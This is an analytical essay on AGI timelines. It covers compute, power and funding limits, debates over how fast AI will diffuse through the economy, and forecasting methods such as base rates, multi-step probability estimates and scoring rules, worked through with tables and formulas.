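Based on figures for late 2026, chips are the tightest limit on growth. Power looks likely to become tighter around 2028, when AI would need to add capacity faster than the gas boom did. Money will probably become the main limit at about the end of the decade, unless revenue keeps multiplying. In 2024, Epoch AI ranked power as a tighter limit than chips. Nesov expects money to be the first limit, and one of his commenters expects a shortage of chip factories by about 2028. Dettmers disagrees with all of them because he thinks chips have little room left to improve. Apart from his, these dates are close together, so a company that escapes one limit may soon meet another. Growth in training compute will probably slow by about 2030, though earlier forecasters sounded just as sure.

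AI progress can continue when growth in computing power slows, because algorithms can keep improving. The next table assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2028, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with threefold gains from algorithms. From 2029, it assumes that physical computation grows only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects. The last column assumes that algorithmic gains also fall, to 1.5-fold a year, because researchers have fewer new chips for experiments.

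| Effective compute still needed at the end of 2026 | No slowdown | Computation slows | Algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Late 2028 | Late 2028 | Late 2028 |
| 1,000 times | Late 2029 | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 |
| 10,000 times | Late 2030 | Early 2032 | Early 2035 |
| 1,000,000 times | Late 2032 | Early 2035 | Early 2041 |

The slowdown adds years if AGI is far off, but comes too late to matter if AGI is close. Most of the added years depend on whether algorithmic progress slows too. The effect might also arrive later than the table assumes. One of Nesov's commenters guesses that if growth in computing slowed sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because researchers take time to make full use of the chips they already have.

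Aschenbrenner assumes that each further order of magnitude of effective compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. On that assumption, the yearly chance would fall from about 10% to 6% if growth in computation slows, and to 3% if algorithmic progress slows too. The lost probability would move to later years.

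## How fast can capable AI change the economy and the physical world?

If the chips, power and money last and a company builds AGI in 2030, a drug that the AI designs that year would still have to go through human trials, so patients might not get it until about 2038. New software could reach customers within days, but customers would still have to decide which work to hand over to it and who is responsible for mistakes. AGI could therefore take anywhere from a few years to several decades to transform the economy and the physical world.

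### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AGI is a useful threshold, expect the transformation to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

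| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into one approach |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

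Adaptation takes longest. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that if AI could write complex business software on request, developers would make software for each team rather than expect thousands of companies to adjust their work to one product. He expects that change to take decades, however fast AI improves. His timeline is debatable because a start-up could sell tailored software from its first day, though its customers would still have to change how they work.

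The main historical example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often began by replacing the engine with one large motor and keeping the same layout, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Buteau recounts in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899, and took about forty years from the first power stations to reach half. Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came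 only after 1830, because the industries using it were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't expect AI's abilities to hit a wall, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. They also distinguish deployment, which makes a model available, from diffusion, which is people using it. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the thinking model automatically, so their example also shows that a barrier to diffusion can fall quickly.

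They expect the same delays even if AI starts to improve itself, because the obstacles lie outside the AI, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to building self-improving AI, but METR's report on Anthropic has made that judgment harder to defend.

The stages also affect each other. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that in *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think each invention depends on what people learn from using the last one. Driverless cars, for example, needed years on real roads. If most jobs are like driving, slow adoption would delay AGI itself as well as its effects.

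### When the slowest task sets the pace

Economists expect delay because most products require many tasks, and doing one very well doesn't make up for doing another slowly. Charles Jones of Stanford calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive.

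Suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. Output would then multiply by:

G = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of today's costs spent on those tasks. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and is below 1 when there are weak links. When σ is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy.

| Share of costs automated | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
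|---|---|---|
| 2% | Up 0.7% | Up 2% |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. The gain would be larger if software took over other tasks, because s would rise. The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If everyone whose work AI took over moved into the remaining tasks, the gains in the 50% row would double again.

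Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past growth to automation. They warn that their numbers may change, and some already have. The three-point figure comes from the March version, while the version that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quoted in February gave five.

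The paper's forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that it forecasts output 4% higher by 2040, or less than 0.3% a year, and a growth explosion that becomes detectable some time after 2100. The paper's fastest scenario assumes that everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30%, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in under six years, and one growing at 30% doubles in under three.

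Both sides could accept the formula. In the σ = 0.5 column, going from 90% to 99% automation matters far more than going from nothing to 50%, so Jones argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Someone who thinks AI will soon do every task should expect small effects for years and then very large ones, while someone who thinks a few tasks will always need people should expect the effects to stay small.

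### Delays that faster thinking doesn't remove

Some tasks take time however clever the person or machine in charge. The durations below are rough and vary by country.

| Process | Typical time | What remains when the thinking is free |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a drug in people and getting approval | 6–9 years | Patients' bodies need time to respond |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 2–4 years | Construction, then installing and tuning machines |
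| Building a gas power plant | About 2 years, after a wait for turbines | Making the turbines, construction |
| Building a nuclear reactor | 5–10 years or more | Construction, inspection, permits |
| Breeding a new crop variety | 7–12 years | Plants have to grow |
| Measuring five-year cancer survival | 5 years | Five years |

AI could still do a great deal within these limits. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, but the first would arrive no sooner. Forecasters should therefore estimate separately when the benefits begin and how large they become.

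Much of the time projects usually take is avoidable waiting. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised Covid vaccine in 11 months. They overlapped stages that companies normally run one after another, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The final trial still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. It took an emergency to make this speed possible, and institutions don't always act even when delay is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

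Robots matter most here because they could do the building. Factories installed about half a million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms fixed in one place. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, making a billion robots would take 11 years; if it doubled every two years, it would take nearly 20. The world has more than three billion workers, so even very fast growth from today's base would leave most physical work to people for about a decade.

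### What companies report so far

The best measure of adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. According to TechInformed, it was just over 21% in the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years can mislead because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. The Bureau used to ask whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether they use it in any part of the business.

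The share also depends on what one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. None of these figures measures how much work AI does. In a 2025 talk, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity rises by 0.1–0.9%.

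Employees' gains have been slow to reach company profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who said it had added to their company's operating profit was essentially unchanged from a year earlier. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller companies stayed at 22%. Profit is an imperfect measure, because a company whose rivals also use AI may have to pass its savings on to customers. Output or prices should then change even if profits don't.

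The most direct evidence of weak links comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't.

| What they measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Code changes, adding interactive agents | 140% |
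| Code changes, adding autonomous agents | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan. App stores gained somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If the same elasticity applies between coding and the rest of the work, and coding is 57% of the work, then 180% more code yields 30% more releases, and unlimited code would yield only 33% more. On those assumptions, better coding agents would add almost no further releases until AI also took over reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. But newer agents are starting to do some of that work, and projects begun with new tools may not have reached their first release yet.

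National statistics are less informative. American output grew 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew 0.1%, which looks like a jump in productivity. *The Economist* considers the evidence that AI caused it thin, since the gap between output and employment growth has been at least two points in nearly a third of years since 1950 (article also published in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*). Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI will raise productivity growth, partly because it is also a tool for invention.

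### The case for faster change

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against the view that capable AI will take decades to change the economy. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Google took 19 years from its founding to earn that much in a year. Revenue is also better evidence of usefulness than how many people have tried a chatbot. But the total equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and companies can buy a tool long before they get much from it.

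AI may also face fewer obstacles than electricity did. Factory owners had to put up new buildings, while most offices already have computers, networks and digital records. Costis Maglaras of Columbia Business School expects the transition to take years rather than decades, because companies have spent 25 years on data and digitisation. AI can help with its own adoption by connecting old software, rewriting procedures and training staff. An agent that could join a company the way a remote employee does would require far less reorganisation than a dynamo did, and new companies could build themselves around such agents and undercut the old ones. But OpenAI currently sends engineers to help customers use its models, so adoption still takes a lot of human work.

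The historical comparison doesn't settle the question either. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier inventions. Krugman thinks electrification is a good parallel, but he would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which needed no radical new technology, and to the computer boom, which faded early. The three cases suggest that the arrival of an invention is a poor guide to the timing of growth.

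Models of explosive growth give a reason to expect the economy to grow much faster than it has in the past. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, which increased food production and allowed populations to grow further. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the objections and finds such growth plausible, but not certain, if AI can broadly replace human labour. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) links investment in computing to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to economic growth.

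The simplest version assumes that robots do all the work, including making robots. Output then grows in line with the stock of machines and buildings:

g = iA − d

Here g is yearly growth, i is the share of output reinvested, A is yearly output per dollar of capital and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Rich economies produce about a dollar of output a year for every three dollars of capital. The table sets d at 5%.

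| Output per dollar of capital | Growth if a quarter is reinvested | Growth if half is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33, about today's level | 3% | 12% |
| $0.70 | 13% | 30% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 45% |

Even with full automation, growth in this table is explosive only if capital becomes about twice as productive and people reinvest half of output. The productivity gain is believable if machines run all night and AI keeps improving them. The table also assumes that each investment comes into use after a year. If construction took three years, the 45% growth rate in the bottom corner would fall to 26%. Slower construction reduces the growth rate without preventing a boom, and robots that built factories faster would raise it again.

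This arithmetic would not hold if there were a task that only people could do or a permit that only they could grant. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded, while a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Observations that would favour each side

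Another benchmark record would favour neither view, since Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI's abilities to keep growing. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are little evidence either way, because the weak-link formula predicts them as long as people still do half the work.

The ratio of software releases to code written would be more informative. If agents write ten times as much code by 2028 but releases are still up by only about a third, the weak links are still limiting output. If releases and total use of software start to catch up, AI is taking over the rest of the job. The same comparison would work in other fields, such as drugs designed versus drugs approved, though it would take most of a decade to get an answer.

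If productivity across the American economy grew more than 4% a year for several years, that would be strong evidence against the slow view, since growth averaged just under 3% even during the postwar boom. The slow view would become more plausible if agents could reliably do most office work without supervision and productivity growth still hadn't risen five years later.

Models that predict explosive growth depend most on robots, so the key measure is the hours of human work needed to make each robot, including its parts and materials. Robots are beginning to build robots if those hours halve every year or two while robot output doubles, but not if output grows only as fast as companies can hire people to make them.

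## How can the checks be combined into a probability?

Suppose someone says that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. Chips, power, performance on real work and the pace of research each give reasons to move that date, but they don't add up to a probability by themselves. This procedure works for any stated date:

1. Fix the milestone, including whether it covers physical work and what the AI may cost to run.
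2. Start from a base rate, meaning how often similar efforts have succeeded.
3. List what still has to happen.
4. Put a range on each item instead of a single number.
5. Combine the items, allowing for those that tend to succeed or fail together.
6. Change one input at a time to find out which one moves the answer most.

### A base rate from seventy years without AGI

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He added two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and used the proportion of all the days that had a sunrise. The same method can be applied to AGI by treating each year since the Dartmouth project of 1956 as a failed attempt. After n failures, the chance of success is 1/(n + 2) in the next year and m/(n + m + 1) within the next m years. With 70 failures,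 that gives 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out a serious problem with this rule. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, so someone using it in 1956 would have been nearly certain of AGI by 1966. If a try lasts a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%. Davidson's solution is to choose a lower chance for the first year, 1/X, by looking at other ambitious projects. The chance of success within the next m years then becomes:

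P = m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson preferred values of X between 100 and 1,000. His best guess, 300, gave a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036.

He also tried counting research instead of years. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while a typical research field grows by 4.3%. If each 1% increase in the total research done so far has the same chance of producing AGI, one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years. The computing power used for training has grown even faster. Davidson's central estimates for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted computation, both below the 20% that Laplace's rule had given. The next table applies his method to the ten years from the end of 2026. Its last row assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

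| What counts as a try | X = 2 (Laplace) | X = 100 | X = 300 | X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Growth in research | 12% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Growth in computation | 21% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

Counting research makes no difference in the Laplace column because it multiplies past failures and future tries by the same factor. It raises the estimate when X is large, because past failures then barely lower the estimate while each additional future try raises it. The computation row is higher still because the largest runs are growing faster now than they did on average over the past 70 years. If their growth slows to 1.4-fold a year after 2028, as Nesov expects, the 10% falls to about 5%.

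Davidson's cautious case implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. GPT-6 Astra's run probably passed that ten years early. His method counts the extra computation as failed tries, because it didn't produce AGI.

### Which projects are similar?

The choice of X depends on which other projects resemble AGI, a question with no agreed answer. Davidson used four comparisons and considered them all weak.

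| Comparison | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious guess 1/300, optimistic 1/50 |
| Inventions that transform work and society | At most 1/130 |
| All the transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | At most 1/100 |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson had the best data for mathematical conjectures, but he thought they were the least relevant comparison. He thought the first comparison was the most relevant, but his 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, were all successes. Someone who thinks AGI belongs with the projects that never worked will choose a much larger X, and the method can't prove them wrong. But Davidson found that a person can get below about 5% by 2036 only if they would have expected, before the research began, that AGI would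 take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 aren't enough to justify a probability that low.

Another objection is that the model treats every year as an equal try at building AGI, although nobody could have built it in 1956. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists this assumption among the model's foundations. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years their results were within a factor of two of the simple version's.

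A larger weakness is that a base rate ignores everything people know about current AI. It would have been the same in 2026 if language models had never been invented. A base rate is therefore a good first estimate, but it needs to be adjusted for what is known about current AI.

### Why plans and stories produce early dates

People often skip the base rate because they already have a plan. In 1994 Roger Buehler and his colleagues reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In this error, called the planning fallacy, people imagine the steps going as intended and forget how long their previous projects took. Daniel Kahneman, who named it with Amos Tversky, recommended taking the "outside view", which means asking how long similar projects took before considering the details of the current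 one.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though relations could also break off without an invasion. A scenario like *AI 2027* can have the same effect, because each added event makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told.

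Both mistakes make predicted dates too early, but they don't affect every kind of forecast. Someone who extends a trend in benchmark scores isn't imagining a plan, and since 2021 benchmark forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. The planning fallacy is a greater risk when the milestone requires people to finish a list of projects, such as building a data centre, training a model on it and getting companies to adopt it.

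### Five steps at 60%

The obvious remedy seems to be to write down the steps and multiply their probabilities. If five things must happen and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is 0.6^5, or about 8%, which is lower than most people would guess. Kahneman and Tversky explained why in a 1974 passage reprinted by the blog Farnam Street. People start from the chance of a single step and don't adjust far enough, so they overestimate the chance that every step succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

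But 8% is right only if the steps are independent. If either all of them happen or none do, the probability is 60%. Most real cases are in between. Suppose AI research is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and each step has a 90% chance if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 30%.

A forecaster can also multiply the probabilities step by step, as long as each one accounts for the earlier successes. The first step has a 60% chance. If it succeeds, research is probably easy, so the second has a 75% chance, and the remaining three have 84%, 88% and 89%. Multiplying these gives the same 30%. Using 60% for every step would ignore what the earlier successes show about how easy research is.

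Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump had about a 2% chance overall, but he won. One such case doesn't discredit multiplication, since 2% events do happen. But if a candidate survives three stages, the original estimates were probably too low. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 95%, and they leave out other routes to the same result, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

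### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known AI forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with good results in several forecasting tournaments. Their demanding milestone requires that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that people have deployed it at scale. The last column shows what the total probability would be if one step were certain and the others stayed the same.

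| What must happen | Their estimate | Total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 38% (five steps combined) | 1.1% |
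| All of these | 0.4% | |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated being accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They say their estimates already assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world approaching AGI than they are now. They also admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low answer. Their estimates average about 58% per step. An average of 79% would give a final probability of 10%, and 93% would give 50%, so a fairly modest bias in each step could change the result greatly.

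The low total comes from several steps combined, and three of them depend on algorithms. Better algorithms would make AI cheaper to run, help it learn faster and reduce the number of chips it needs. If one breakthrough made those three steps certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to 14%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection. A war or a chip shortage would delay AGI without making it impossible, so he argued that the forecasters should add up the delays instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding them. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2035 if all went well, and each of five possible setbacks has a 40% chance of happening and would delay it by four years. AGI would still arrive by 2043 if no more than two of them happened, and the chance of that is 68%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each setback gives 8%. This is a strong objection to the derailment steps,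 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reply about conditional probabilities doesn't answer it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's cost estimate also looks too pessimistic now. They assumed that a brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Even at 10^20, matching one person would take about 50,000 H100s. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. At 50,000 H100s each, they would have needed 500 million, more than ten times the world's stock. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for AI that needs 10,000 times less computation than a brain, and mathematics is only one kind of work, but their 16% should probably be higher. A low total could still be justified, because cheap robots that do nearly all physical work by 2043 would be a remarkable achievement even if AI could do every office job in 2030.

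### One forecast from start to finish

The following example goes through the whole procedure with illustrative inputs. The milestone is AI that can do any office job, excluding physical work, as well as an average professional and at no greater cost.

The base rate is Laplace's 12% for ten years. The detailed part of the forecast requires that the time horizon grow long enough and that researchers find anything essential that current methods may lack, such as the ability to learn on the job.

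Models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. That length would have to double 5.6 times to reach a year, and closing the gap between benchmarks and real work might take another two to five doublings. The forecast therefore uses nine doublings, with an 80% range of 4.5 to 18, and an average doubling time of six months, with an 80% range of four to nine months. The range of doubling times allows for AI speeding up research and for shortages slowing it down.

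Nine doublings at six months each take 4.5 years. The 80% range for the wait is two to ten years. This is narrower than the 1.5 to 13.5 years that comes from multiplying the two best cases and the two worst, because the number of doublings and the time per doubling are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction.

The forecast gives a 40% chance that AI needs a missing idea, and a 10% chance each year that someone finds it and makes it work. Finally, it gives 20% of the weight to the base rate, in case the detailed model is wrong in a way its author hasn't noticed. The chance of reaching the milestone within t years of the end of 2026 is then:

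P(t) = 0.8 × Φ(ln(t/4.5)/0.63) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9^t) + 0.2 × t/(71 + t)

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The formula treats the growth of the horizon and the search for the idea as independent. If AI sped up both, they would tend to finish early together, and the chances below would be somewhat higher.

| By the end of | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 6% |
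| 2030 | 26% |
| 2032 | 44% |
| 2036 | 64% |
| 2046 | 80% |

The most likely single year is 2030, but the median is late 2033. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Changed to | Median moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 9 | 4.5 or 18 | Early 2031 or late 2038 |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 4 or 9 months | Early 2032 or mid-2036 |
| Chance that AI needs a missing idea | 40% | 10% or 70% | Mid-2032 or mid-2035 |
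| Chance each year of finding it | 10% | 20% or 3% | End of 2032 or late 2035 |
| Weight on the base rate | 20% | 0% or 50% | Mid-2032 or mid-2039 |

The probability depends most on the number of doublings, then on the weight given to the base rate. Both get less attention than the doubling time, perhaps because METR publishes a doubling time and nobody can look up the other two. Halving the number of doublings raises the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 from 26% to 49%. Someone who accepts the other inputs but puts that chance at about 50% would need to explain why half as many doublings would be enough.

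### Scoring a forecast before its date arrives

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, so scoring rules average over many forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 26% chance can expect a score of 0.19 if she reports 26%, but 0.31 if she reports 60% to get attention. Scoring rules like this one, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe, are called "proper".

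The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities, so a logarithmic score works better for forecasts like the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave for their milestone arriving by 2043. This score is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. The least optimistic judge of the contest they entered gave 10%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2043, their score will be better than the judge's by 0.15. If it has, their score will be worse by 4.6, so they would need to be right about many such questions to make up for being wrong about one.

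Bets give people a reason to be honest, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings paid afterwards. Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2030. That would be a real return of about 5.5% a year for Caplan, so the terms depend on interest rates as well as on their beliefs.

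Bets on earlier and narrower events are easier to settle. Christiano lost a bet on driverless taxis, having made a median forecast in 2017 that the public could hail them in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The true number was zero or one. Because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had used the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence, he also asked them to forecast when cars would drive themselves as well as people do. If driving turned out to need far less computation than they assumed a brain uses, readers could lower their estimate of the computation AGI needs long before 2043.

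A forecaster can choose such indicators in advance and write down how likely each one is if her date is right and if it is wrong. For the illustrative forecast, a good indicator is whether OpenAI's agents reach an 80% horizon of one hour on the company's own research by the end of 2027, up from roughly 16 minutes. Suppose this has an 80% chance of happening if the milestone will arrive by 2030 and a 40% chance if it won't. Success would raise the probability of arrival by 2030 from 26% to 41%, and failure would lower it to 10%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two new probabilities average 26%, as they must if the forecast is consistent. So a forecaster who is already sure that next year's results will bring her date forward should change it now.
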